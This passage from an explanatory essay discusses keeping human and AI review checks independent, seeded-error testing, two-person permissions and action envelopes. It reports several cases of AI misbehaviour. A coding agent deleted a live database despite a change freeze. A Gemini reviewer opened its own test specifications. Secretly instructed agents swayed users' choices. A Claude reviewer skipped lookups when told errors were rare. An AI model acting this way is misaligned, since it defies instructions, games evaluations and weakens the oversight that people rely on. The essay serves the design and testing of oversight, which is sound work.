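Some of these statements are compatible. If an engineer changes a system by hand on an AI tool's advice, the change is AI-assisted even though the AI wrote no code. The two sides also seem to be describing different events, since the note described a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025 and Amazon's reply covers a few outages in a single week. But their statements about whether Amazon introduced the sign-off rule contradict each other, and the published accounts don't settle which is correct.

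Even if it did, a senior engineer's approval would have prevented the wiki mistake only if that engineer knew the page was out of date. An engineer who checked the advice against the same page would have found that it matched.

### The case for lighter human review

Some companies think people should stop reading code altogether. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian software project require a person to review every change.

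For many changes, there is a strong case for developers to read less of the code. Automated tests run the same checks on the thousandth change as on the first. A company that releases a change to a few customers first can withdraw it if something breaks. AI reviewers usually respond within minutes and, according to Zhong and colleagues' figures, make as many suggestions that get adopted as human reviewers do. People can't read three times as much code with the same care, so requiring them to read everything may only lead them to read all of it badly.

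Quickly withdrawing a change works best when its faults are obvious. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that would have broken the way almost everyone viewed their email. The team realised this only after merging it. Users would soon notice a fault like that, but if a change overcharges one customer in a thousand, months may pass before anyone notices. Restoring the old code also won't refund the money, recover deleted data or make a leaked password secret again.

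Tests are less reassuring if the agent wrote them too. In the shop example, an agent told to refund every duplicate charge would probably write tests confirming that every duplicate gets a refund, and the code would pass them. But a colleague who knew what the shop wanted could spot the mistake by reading the request to the agent, which is much shorter than the code. Reviewers already seem to be paying more attention to intent. In the survey, 71% said their reviews now focused more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed.

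It makes sense to save careful human reading for changes whose faults would appear slowly or be hard to reverse, such as those that affect stored data or access rights. Tests and AI reviews do little to stop a dishonest developer who controls them, so a team worried about sabotage still needs a second person to review changes to the tests and the AI reviewer's instructions.

A team that reads less code may also know less about its own system. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and they propose audits of whether the people responsible for AI-written work understand it. Respondents to Newman and colleagues' survey were divided on whether code review had become less valuable for maintaining an understanding of the code, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. One interviewee was reluctant to let a review agent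 run unattended because reading other people's changes was the main way of finding out what was happening in the product.

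## Ways to keep the second check independent

A team that has merged its checks into one assisted review can restore part of what the second person supplied without having two people read everything in full. Several designs do this, and each restores a different part.

| Design | What it can restore |
|---|---|
| The reviewer judges before seeing the AI's verdict | Part of the second chance to spot an error |
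| A second person reads some items blind | A second chance to spot an error, and a second person who answers for those items |
| A different kind of checker | A second chance to spot an error, and different information |
| Permissions that need two people | The split in the power to act, and a second person who answers for the result |
| Delays and reversible actions | Time to stop or correct an action |

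### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

The simplest change is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. A security operations centre might do this to train junior analysts, but experienced reviewers can also work this way and look again whenever the two answers differ.

A cognitive forcing function is a design that pushes people to think for themselves. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that such designs reduced overreliance on AI significantly more than explanations of the AI's recommendations did. But the designs that improved people's decisions were not the ones they liked and trusted most, so a manager who chooses a tool by asking its users may choose the wrong one. The designs also helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them least.

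*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals, in which reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can open the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it also gives the AI's reasons with excerpts from the document, so the reviewer can check a disputed point without starting again. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a single research paper and did not measure whether it helped reviewers catch more errors.

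The gain depends on how much of the reviewer's attention the design restores. In the earlier example with the 13.7% escape rate, the AI missed 15% of errors and the reviewer missed 80% of those. If judging first restored the reviewer's full attention, they might miss only half of them, and the escape rate would fall to 0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 9.2%, almost as low as the rate for two people without AI. But someone who has committed to a verdict may defend it. The gain would disappear if the reviewer began to dismiss just over 7% of the AI's correct flags instead of 2%.

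Ghanem presents the benefit as an untested hypothesis. He predicts that a reviewer's misses will overlap more with the machine's when the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first, and he would abandon the idea if the order made no difference. Hiding a colleague's verdict also makes sense, because Cymek and Manzey's second checkers put in less effort only when they could see the first checker's verdict.

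Recording a first judgement also makes it possible to measure how often people abandon a right answer after seeing wrong AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) counted the cases in which a pathologist's first estimate was right but the AI's prediction and the final, AI-assisted assessment were both wrong, then divided by the total number of AI-assisted assessments. With a very accurate AI, that share would be small even if people followed every one of its mistakes. To measure how easily bad advice sways its reviewers, an organisation should instead divide by the number of cases in which the AI was wrong and the reviewer's first judgement was right.

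The main drawback of having reviewers read each item before getting any help is the extra time it takes. A hurried reviewer can also type a careless guess, wait for the AI's answer and adopt it. Reviewers can't judge AI-written code before seeing the AI's work, but they can first read the request and note what the change should do. Ghanem would have people review code that controls logins before they see the AI's explanation of it.

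### A blind second look at some of the work

Most organisations can't afford to have a second person read everything without seeing the first reviewer's verdict or the AI's, so they have to choose which cases get a second reading. The MASAI trial, for instance, used a second radiologist only for examinations with the highest AI score.

If the AI's score alone decides which items get a second review, the second reviewer won't see the errors that the AI confidently misses, which are also the ones most likely to get past the first reviewer. Suppose an assistant rates a forged invoice as almost certainly genuine. The first reviewer sees that rating and will probably agree, and because of the same rating, nobody reads the invoice again.

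*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how unreliable such a rule can be. Eight set-ups of the same older model, GPT-4o, sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. The set-ups differed in details such as whether the prompt included examples, but their accuracy against human coding ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke then applied the same rule to all eight, flagging any answer with a score below 0.99 for a person to check.

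| Set-up | Flagged for review | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36.0% | 69.6% | 83.6% |
| Reasons step by step first | 0.9% | 68.5% | 68.7% |

With the standard set-up, the review rule found many of the doubtful answers. When the model reasoned first, the rule flagged almost nothing, and the answers it let through were no better than the rest, possibly because the software took the confidence score from a point before the final answer. The result therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident, but it does mean that someone who edits a prompt could switch off most of the human review without changing the review rule.

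A team could instead send a person the items on which several AI set-ups disagree. Yorke's set-ups disagreed on 291 questions, about a quarter of the total. By calculation from Yorke's figures, those questions included nearly half of the standard set-up's disagreements with the human coders, so this method would find about twice as many of those disagreements as a random selection of the same size. But on another 191 questions, all eight set-ups chose the same topic and the human coders chose a different one. The human coders may have been wrong about some of these, but a person who read only the questions on which the set-ups disagreed would not see them.

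A random sample reaches items the AI rated safe because the selection doesn't depend on the AI's rating. Neither the AI nor the first reviewer should select the sample, and the first reviewer shouldn't know which items a second reviewer will read. It also helps to mix the random items with the risky ones, since a second reviewer who knows that an item was rated safe will expect to find nothing wrong.

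Suppose a team handles 1,000 items a week and 50 of them contain errors. If one assisted reviewer misses 13.7% of the errors, about 7 get through. A blind second reader who spots half of the missed errors in the items they read would catch about 3.4 a week by reading everything, or about 0.7 by reading a random 20%. At five minutes per item, reading everything takes 83 hours a week and reading the sample takes 17. Either way, each error caught takes about 24 hours of reading, because sampling reduces the errors caught and the reading time by the same proportion. At £40 an hour, that is nearly £1,000 per error.

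Targeted readings can catch far more errors per hour than random ones. Suppose the AI's risk score places half of the escaped errors among the riskiest 100 items. Reading those takes 8 hours and catches about 1.7 errors, or one every 5 hours. Reading a random tenth of the other 900 takes another 7.5 hours and catches about 0.17 more.

The comparison that favors targeted readings over random ones assumes that the risk score works. If a new version of the model rated every escaped error as safe, the targeted readings would catch none of them. The random readings would catch about one every three weeks, and the first catch might be the only sign that the score had stopped working.

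Second readers also raise false alarms. If they object to 2% of the sound items, having them read everything creates about 19 unnecessary disputes a week. Whoever settles disputes may also wrongly dismiss some valid objections, as arbitrators did in breast screening.

Ghanem also predicts that when there is a lot of work, carefully auditing a sample will catch more errors than asking people to approve every item. This hypothesis would be wrong if approvers stayed equally careful as the volume rose. Studies of double checks in hospitals make it plausible, but an audit can catch errors only in the items it samples. If only one in ten actions that could do great harm is audited, the other nine go unexamined.

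### A different kind of checker

The second check can come from something other than a person. A different AI model is the easiest option to arrange, and the experiments with AI-written programs suggest that it helps somewhat. But Ghanem points out that changing the supplier removes only some of what two models have in common. Both may have been trained on the same public code, and one may be derived from the other. He cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs from nine models, in which at least 62% of the programs had security flaws and the models made broadly the same mistakes.

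Two models can also share errors if both read the same outdated wiki page or AI-written summary, so each needs the original evidence. They should also reach their verdicts separately. Zietsman cites research by Pappu and colleagues in which teams of different models did up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The models looked for agreement instead of deferring to the expert.

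Leaving the first verdict out of an AI checker's instructions may not be enough to keep the checker blind to it. In one of Zietsman's experiments, the Gemini reviewer opened files on the computer that contained the test's specifications, so Zietsman had to repeat the runs with those files blocked. An AI reviewer with access to a team's shared folders could read a colleague's comments the same way, and nobody would know unless they checked which files it had opened.

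Tools that apply fixed rules differ more from a language model than another language model does. They might block any payment above a certain size, or stop a program that tries to use memory it shouldn't. These tools don't learn from examples, so they don't pick up a model's blind spots. Fully automatic checking can also be very good. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, systems working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and 18 real ones that nobody had known about.

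A fixed rule catches only the faults it was written to catch. A memory checker, for example, will pass a program that refunds the wrong customers. To catch that kind of mistake, a checker needs a written statement of what the program is supposed to do.

An accident in Zietsman's work suggests how much a written statement of the rules can help. Zietsman planted bugs that broke specialist rules in fields such as insurance and tax, but the code comments initially stated those rules. Claude was comparing the code with the comments, so the test didn't measure what it knew. After Zietsman removed the rules, Claude caught three of the five bugs in every run, a fourth in four of five runs, and the last, which involved a convention for estimating interest rates, in none. In all five reviews of that function, it raised a different concern and declared the calculation correct. Five bugs are a small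 sample, but a team could try writing down its rules before it pays for a second AI reviewer.

Teams can turn a written rule into an automatic test. For the shop that charged some customers twice, the test might require a refund for a customer who complained and none for one who did not. Someone who knows what the shop wants has to write or approve the rule, or the test may only confirm the developer's misunderstanding. Ghanem similarly argues from theory that as fixed tools become able to do more of the checking, more of the remaining human work is deciding whether the specification is right.

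Setting up the checks takes time, as does updating them when the rules change, but running them takes very little effort. They suit work with stable rules that people can state clearly. They are less useful to a radiologist or a security analyst, who often can't write down everything that makes a case look suspicious.

### Two people, with no agent as the second

One developer may run both the agent that writes a change and the agent that approves it. To stop people approving their own work this way, software has to identify the person behind each account. Each agent needs its own account, linked to the person who started it. The software then treats that person and all of their agents as one party, and rejects any approval from the party that did the work.

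If one clerk's agent enters a payment and another clerk's agent releases it, two people are formally responsible, but it's possible that neither has looked at it. Final approval should therefore require something an agent can't operate, such as a physical security key that the approver has to touch each time. A password is too weak, because an agent that controls a web browser may be able to press the approval button after its user has logged in.

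The same protection has to cover the rules, such as an agent's spending limit or the list of approvers. Ghanem would always leave some decisions to people, including whether to change the specification, the models or the limits on what an AI may do, and whether to switch off a control. He would also make the person who answers for the system independent of the team that builds or runs its models.

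The evidence for dividing power comes mainly from cases such as Barings, not from experiments. The rule takes less reading time than a full second review, because the second person can concentrate on the riskiest decisions, but work has to wait when that person is away. A small team may have nobody to approve an urgent repair at night. It could let one person act alone in an emergency, provided the software alerts a colleague immediately and that colleague reviews the action the next day. Two people can still collude, and they can also share an honest misunderstanding, as happened with Citibank's Revlon payment.

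### Europe's rule for biometric matches

The EU's AI Act requires two human checks for one kind of AI system it classes as high-risk, remote biometric identification. This means recognising people from a distance without their active involvement, for example by comparing faces in CCTV pictures with a database. Under Article 14(5), an organisation may not act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, shows no change to this wording in that summer's amendments to the Act.

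The requirement has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It also doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. According to the European Commission, a camera at a stadium entrance that checks whether people stepping in front of it are banned is also exempt, because those people take an active part.

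The rule applies from 2 December 2027, under the amended *Article 113*. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* shows that the Act covers systems already in use before the start date only on certain conditions. The EU postponed its deadlines for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one of those standards, on quality management, had been published, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

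The law allows a weak version of the check. The passage explaining the rule, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Recital 73*, lets one of the two people be the system's operator and says that automatic records of the separate verifications could be enough. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the system's logs to identify the people who took part. But a log with two names can't show how carefully either person compared the faces.

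"Separately" probably rules out one person confirming a match on behalf of both. But the article doesn't explicitly require that the first person's verdict be hidden from the second, and both people start from a match the AI proposed. To keep the second verification independent, an organisation should show the second person the original images without the first verdict or the AI's confidence score.

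Even a careful version of the check can catch false matches but not missed ones. Catching a false match before anyone acts on it fits the law's concern with the harm that a wrong match does to the person identified. If the system fails to recognise someone, the two people have no match to verify.

### Delays and actions that people can undo

Some decisions can't wait for a second person. If a computer is sending customer files to a thief at 2 a.m., an approval at 9 a.m. is too late. Ghanem suggests that a named person agree in advance which actions the AI may take by itself and within what limits. Ghanem calls this agreement an action envelope. Every action inside the envelope must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The AI takes these actions immediately, and people check a sample afterwards. Any action outside the envelope waits for approval, and if it can't wait,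 the AI may not take it.

These are some of his examples, in simpler terms:

| Action | What the AI may do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sort and rank alerts | Act alone | The ranking changes nothing on the network |
| Block an outside address | Act at once, within limits | The block expires automatically |
| Disconnect a live server | Act at once, within limits | Staff have tested how to restore it |
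| Change code that controls logins | Prepare the change | A person approves it first |
| Change what the system is meant to do | Draft the change | A person decides |

For the 2 a.m. transfer, the assistant might block the outside address for an hour and wake the analyst on call. This would delay the transfer if it was a backup, but would give the analyst an hour to confirm a theft and disconnect the computer. The time limit stops a mistaken block from lasting for days, but an attacker can wait for it to end, so the analyst needs to be able to extend the block.

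Limits that the software enforces are safer than instructions to the agent. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database, even though its users had declared a freeze on all changes. They recovered the data from a saved copy. The platform's owner then separated test data from live data, made it easier to restore earlier versions, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. A more strongly worded instruction would have been a poor substitute for these changes, because the agent had already ignored one instruction.

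Delays work similarly for actions that people can't undo. A bank might hold the first payment to any new supplier for a day and notify someone other than the clerk who entered it. Notifying a second person is essential, since an overnight wait alone did not stop Citigroup's $81 trillion credit. The software should also cancel a payment that nobody has approved by the deadline, since releasing it automatically would treat a colleague's absence as approval.

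Actions that are reversible one at a time can still do damage in bulk. A shop can recover one mistaken refund of £20, but probably not 5,000 of them. An envelope therefore needs a limit on the total as well as on each action.

Ghanem's framework is based on argument rather than experiment. It leaves each organisation to decide what counts as a serious consequence or a tolerable delay, so two careful organisations could draw very different envelopes from it. It also does nothing to help people notice errors.

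### Whether this gives back the time AI saved

Permissions, fixed rules and action envelopes take effort to set up but add little reading, so they mostly preserve the time an organisation saves by using an assistant. Losing that time is a much stronger objection to designs that require people to read items without help.

To estimate the time involved in the weekly example, suppose an unaided reading takes five minutes and an assisted one takes two. Someone who judges first needs six minutes, five to read and one to compare verdicts. The first row below uses the earlier 9% escape rate for two people without AI, and the other rows use the assumptions already given.

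| Arrangement for 1,000 items a week | Hours | Errors that escape |
|---|---|---|
| Two people without AI | 167 | 4.5 |
| One assisted reviewer | 33 | 6.9 |
| The same, plus a blind reading of a random 20% | 50 | 6.2 |
| The same, plus blind readings of the riskiest 10% and a random tenth of the rest | 49 | 5.0 |
| One assisted reviewer who judges everything first | 100 | 4.6 |
| One assisted reviewer, plus a blind reading of everything | 117 | 3.4 |

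Merging the two checks saves 133 hours a week and lets about two more errors through. Combining targeted and random readings uses 16 of those hours and prevents most of the additional errors. Even a blind reading of everything takes less time than the old arrangement and lets fewer errors through, because the first reviewer still works quickly and the second doesn't rely on the AI.

The most doubtful assumption behind these results is that the risk score finds half of the escaped errors. If it were no better than chance, the combined readings would leave about 6.2 errors instead of 5.0, about as many as a purely random sample would. The gain from judging first is also uncertain, because nobody has shown that judging first fully restores a reviewer's attention. If the assistant saves less time than its users believe, every arrangement that includes it will take longer than shown in the table.

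The objection is right when errors do little damage. At £40 an hour, the targeted readings cost about £195 for each error they catch. If a typical error costs £50 to fix and does no other harm, the team would do better to correct errors as they come to light and save the reading time. If a typical error is a £48,000 payment to a thief, even reading everything twice would be cheap by comparison.

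## Testing whether the second check still works

The escape rates in these estimates depend on assumptions about how many of the AI's misses a reviewer will catch. An organisation can measure this itself, but its existing records are usually little help.

### What approvals and agreement can't show

A count of approvals shows only that somebody approved the work. The reviewer's rate of agreement with the AI is almost as uninformative, because it is high both when the AI is accurate and when the reviewer isn't paying attention. Suppose an AI judges 1,000 items and gets 20 wrong. A perfect reviewer agrees with 98% of its verdicts, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading it agrees with 100%. A batch of 50 items has a 36% chance of containing no AI mistakes, in which case the two reviewers' records would be identical.

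A low override rate has the same problem. Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes isn't really reviewing. That is a fair conclusion after a thousand items, but it requires knowing how often the machine is wrong. A higher rate doesn't prove much either, since the 20 verdicts a reviewer overrides may all have been correct.

High agreement can also be a sign of the AI's influence. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secretly been told to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that organisations can keep human oversight in name while losing the ability to scrutinise the machine's recommendations. They suggest making people justify important decisions in their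 own words. However, a hurried reviewer could have an assistant write the justification.

### A test with seeded errors

Seeded errors get round this problem because the organisation already knows the right answers. A test could work like this:

1. Collect 200 errors of the kinds that matter, from past incidents, customer complaints and specialists who can invent new ones. Errors that the old checks caught are the easiest to find, but a set made only of those leaves out whatever the old checks missed.
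2. Mix them with many sound items, so that reviewers can't assume something is wrong and the test also counts false alarms.
3. Run the AI on everything and record its verdicts.
4. Have reviewers judge half the items unaided and the other half after seeing the AI's output.
5. Have equally skilled reviewers do the reverse, so that nobody judges the same item twice.
6. Compare what the AI and the reviewers missed.

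These illustrative numbers show how the AI and the unaided reviewers might compare.

| | Reviewer catches | Reviewer misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catches | 152 | 18 | 170 |
| AI misses | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 164 | 36 | 200 |

If the AI and the reviewer missed errors independently, both would miss 5.4 of the 200 (15% × 18% × 200). They actually both miss the same 18, so the coincident-failure ratio is 18 ÷ 5.4, or about 3.3.

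Now suppose that reviewers who see the AI's output first let through 24 of its 30 misses instead of 18. Seeing the output first led to the six additional errors, so hiding the AI's verdict until reviewers have made their own judgment might help them catch those six. But reviewers who had never seen the AI's output also missed the other 18. The organisation probably needs a different kind of checker to catch those.

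The test should also count the errors that the AI's output helps reviewers catch. Unaided reviewers missed 18 errors that the AI caught. If seeing the AI's flags cuts that number to three, assisted reviewers miss 27 errors in all, compared with 36 without help.

Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of error, because a reviewer may share the AI's blind spots on one kind but not on another. He also recommends repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. If an AI produced the work, the test set should include some of that AI's own mistakes, since a checker may miss those more often than errors somebody else planted.

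Where the organisation plants the errors also matters, because reviewers could catch every planted error they see while most errors never reach a person. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. The researchers therefore propose planting errors across all the agents' activity and counting the share that gets past both the monitors and the people.

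Someone also has to act on an error in time. In an OpenAI incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but it took another 2.5 hours to stop the agent. A test that recorded only whether the behaviour was caught would miss this delay.

Recording what reviewers looked at can help explain their misses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent whose work contained seeded defects, such as code that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. They produced evidence that could have revealed the defect in only 35 of 71 attempts, and some who had this evidence still didn't fix it. They resolved 27.8% of defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. They may have got better at the task or learned to expect defects, so one round of testing may not represent ordinary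 work.

### How many errors a test needs

A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that a reviewer catches every error. A reviewer who misses 5% of errors has about a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row, so a perfect score on 60 seeded errors is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 5%. To lower that limit to 1%, the reviewer would have to catch about 300 seeded errors without a miss.

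Even the test with 200 errors is small for measuring the harm from reading the AI first, because that harm depends only on the 30 errors that the AI missed. With so few errors, the difference between 18 and 24 could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, each group would need to judge about 80 errors that the AI missed. At a 15% miss rate, that means seeding more than 500 errors.

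A more accurate AI makes the test even harder, since it leaves fewer misses to study. A team can save reviewers' time by running the AI on a large set first and then showing them mostly the errors it missed, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms. But reviewers who notice that the AI is often wrong may trust it less than they would at work. Adding reviewers is a poor substitute for adding errors. If ten people judge the same 30 errors, the team gets 300 results but learns little from them about other kinds of errors.

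### Making seeded errors realistic

Airports have long used this kind of test. At many of them, software inserts images of fake guns and bombs into X-rays of real luggage. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 screeners to rate such images from an airport where staff normally spotted 88% of the fakes. About 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for fakes inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for fakes inserted in a bag.

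If screeners recognise some fakes by their flaws, the 88% overstates how well they would spot a real weapon. They might also learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still consider the system useful, because about two-thirds of the images looked realistic. An office could check its own seeded errors by mixing them with real mistakes and asking people outside the test to pick them out. If those people do much better than chance, the seeded errors need to be more realistic.

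The set also needs to include omissions, which someone planting errors may forget if they think only of inserting something wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. All seven that they missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak notes that nobody knows how this mix of errors compares with the mix in real papers. The same uncertainty applies to an organisation's own test, so the miss rate it measures may not match the miss rate in its daily work.

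People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T that was present in only 10% of the displays. Students found more of these rare targets when the researchers added displays that always contained a T and told the students afterwards where it was. But later experiments suggested that this helped mainly with targets that resembled the added ones.

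Regular seeding may therefore make reviewers better at their work, but it may also make a check look better at catching other kinds of error than it is. Changing the seeded errors should help. Airports have to replace at least 100 images in their libraries each year, according to *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020). Ghanem would also keep test sets secret, since an attacker who learned their contents could exploit the gaps.

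AI reviewers can be sensitive to the error rate too. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a Claude model reviewed financial drafts and could look up the original figures. When the researchers told it that only 2% of drafts had errors, it didn't look up any figures about three-quarters of the time. It checked more when told that errors were common. A test that announces a high error rate could therefore make an AI reviewer look more careful than it would be in ordinary use.

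### Staff trust and safe removal

Secret tests can feel like traps. An organisation can reduce that feeling by telling staff that it seeds errors and why, without saying when. It also has to decide what happens to someone who misses the errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that under EU rules, many airports retrain screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate and don't let them resume screening until they pass a test.

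Ranking reviewers would be unfair if each person saw only a few seeded errors. Someone who normally catches 90% of errors has a 13% chance of catching 16 or fewer out of 20. It would be better to give reviewers their own results privately and judge the workflow on the combined figures. Cymek's experiments suggest that individual feedback helps people keep up their effort.

The organisation also has to remove every seeded error. Someone outside the team under test should keep a list of the errors, and the software should stop each one before it can do harm, even if everybody approves it. A bank can block a false payment before release. A software team can use a copy of the project that never reaches customers, and a hospital can create a record for an invented patient instead of altering a real one's. After each round, the person with the list checks that none remain.

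A thief who could list a real payment as a test might persuade colleagues not to investigate it, so whoever controls the list shouldn't be able to make payments. An AI reviewer shouldn't be able to open the list, since Zietsman's Gemini reviewer opened the specifications for its own test.

### Who publishes results

One of the clearest published examples comes from the Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory. Analysts in American crime laboratories have to take regular proficiency tests, but they know when they are taking one (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2016). Houston therefore sends test samples through the normal workflow. Hund, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, report that the laboratory submitted 973 of these samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests,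 which suggests that realistic tests are possible even with expert staff. The laboratory had also introduced blind second checks of firearms evidence (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

AI companies publish much less about their human reviewers. Apollo Research has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's monitors by planting failures in records of AI activity. Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, found no published test of the people who review what such monitors flag. Anthropic says it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues want the US government to set a reporting standard that includes the miss rate on planted flaws. They point out that US regulators already require comparable tests in airports and clinical laboratories. But they warn that such tests probably overstate how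 much people normally catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

*Human review*, part of the audit toolkit from Britain's data-protection regulator, the ICO, also suggests a similar test. It lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as a way to make sure that human reviewers' input is meaningful. Organisations can choose whether to do this.

### Other signs of effective review

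Ghanem sets out seven conditions for effective human review of software security work, with indicators for each. In simpler terms, they are:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task without AI | Share of seeded errors caught unaided |
| The reviewer has enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue |
| The reviewer can see the evidence, its source and the AI's uncertainty | Gaps in the records of decisions |
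| The reviewer judges before seeing the AI's verdict | Share of decisions with a recorded first judgement, and how often it differs from the AI's |
| The reviewer stays alert | Share of seeded errors caught over time, and override rate compared with the AI's error rate |
| The reviewer is independent of the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and declared conflicts of interest |
| Someone can stop the system in time | Time taken to stop it in drills |

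The list is useful because a failure on any item suggests what to fix. But Ghanem sets no pass marks and reports no test of whether organisations that meet all seven conditions let fewer errors through. Some of the indicators can look good even when the review is poor. A reviewer can leave a case open for ten minutes while doing something else, or type a careless first judgement. The share of seeded errors caught is harder to fake, as long as reviewers can't tell which errors were seeded.

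### Asking people to explain the work

A reviewer can catch many seeded errors without understanding what the work is for. To test this understanding directly, Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits for AI companies. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and then call in the people responsible at short notice. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain how the work functions, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer the questions.

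Each important part of the work must have at least one person who can answer for it, though nobody has to know everything. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail, based on what people understood when they approved the work. After a fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. Individuals face no penalty, partly so they have less reason to cheat.

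Auditing a sample can reveal a widespread problem fairly quickly. If a quarter of all work would fail, nine random audits have at least a 90% chance of finding a failure, and 17 have a 99% chance. If only 5% would fail, reaching those same chances takes 45 and 90 audits.

Nobody has yet tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues describe their own grading rules as immature. They propose a pilot with at least 22 audits over three months, which would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time. That is around 50 hours per audit, far too much for routine changes to a shop's website. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, it couldn't show whether everyone understood the work or the audits were bad at finding gaps. The pilot could test this by including a few volunteers who had read only an AI summary of the work and checking whether the auditors noticed.

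### Comparing workflows before removing a layer

Before an organisation removes a check, it can run the old and new workflows on the same cases. It should decide beforehand how large an increase in undetected errors it would accept, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers. Different people should staff each workflow, and only the old workflow's decisions should take effect.

When the two workflows disagree about a real case, a specialist who doesn't know which verdict came from which can decide who was right. This won't reveal errors that both workflows missed. For those, the organisation needs seeded errors, plus a careful reading of some of the real cases that both workflows cleared. The results might look like this, again with illustrative numbers:

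| | Two people | One assisted reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes, out of 200 seeded errors | 18 | 27 |
| Serious errors among the escapes | 6 | 3 |
| Reading time per 1,000 items | 167 hours | 33 hours |

The merged workflow misses more errors than the old one but fewer serious ones. If a serious error costs £5,000 and any other costs £50, the errors missed by the merged workflow cost £16,200, compared with £30,600 for the old one. A manager who only counted missed errors would have kept the more expensive workflow. But the result depends on the old workflow missing six serious errors and the merged one missing three, a difference that could easily be chance, so the organisation should test both with many more serious errors before it decides.

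Testing the AI alone would not be enough. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems that answered questions about patients' records, with people reviewing some of the cases. Two systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of cases and the second 29.6%.

Chatrath and colleagues choose the cheapest review rule that meets the target, freeze it, and then test it on new cases. An organisation should do the same with its prompts and review rules, because a team that keeps adjusting them during the trial may produce a workflow that suits only the trial cases. With their method, an organisation can also score some review rules by replaying saved results, but it still needs to watch real reviewers, because they may follow the AI's mistakes.

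People may also be more careful during a trial than they are six months later. The organisation should therefore repeat the seeded test after the change, at the new volume of work, and keep enough trained staff to bring the old layer back. It can also track real errors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests recording what kind of human review each piece of AI-generated work received, how much AI helped with that review, and when any defects were found. A fall in recorded defects might not mean there are fewer defects, though, because removing a layer may also remove the people who used to find them.

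### Testing who can act alone

An organisation also has to check permissions, because seeded errors don't test whether the power to act is split between people. A clerk could catch all 200 errors and still be able to enter and release a payment to their own account. With management's approval, a tester could log in with a clerk's access and try to release a payment the clerk entered, create a second user, or change the AI's instructions. The tester should also try to get one of the clerk's AI agents to approve another's work.

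Sample size matters much less here, since one successful attempt shows that one person can act alone. But a failed attempt rules out only the route the tester tried, so the tests should include back-up systems and emergency procedures. The organisation should repeat the tests whenever somebody changes jobs or an agent gets new access.
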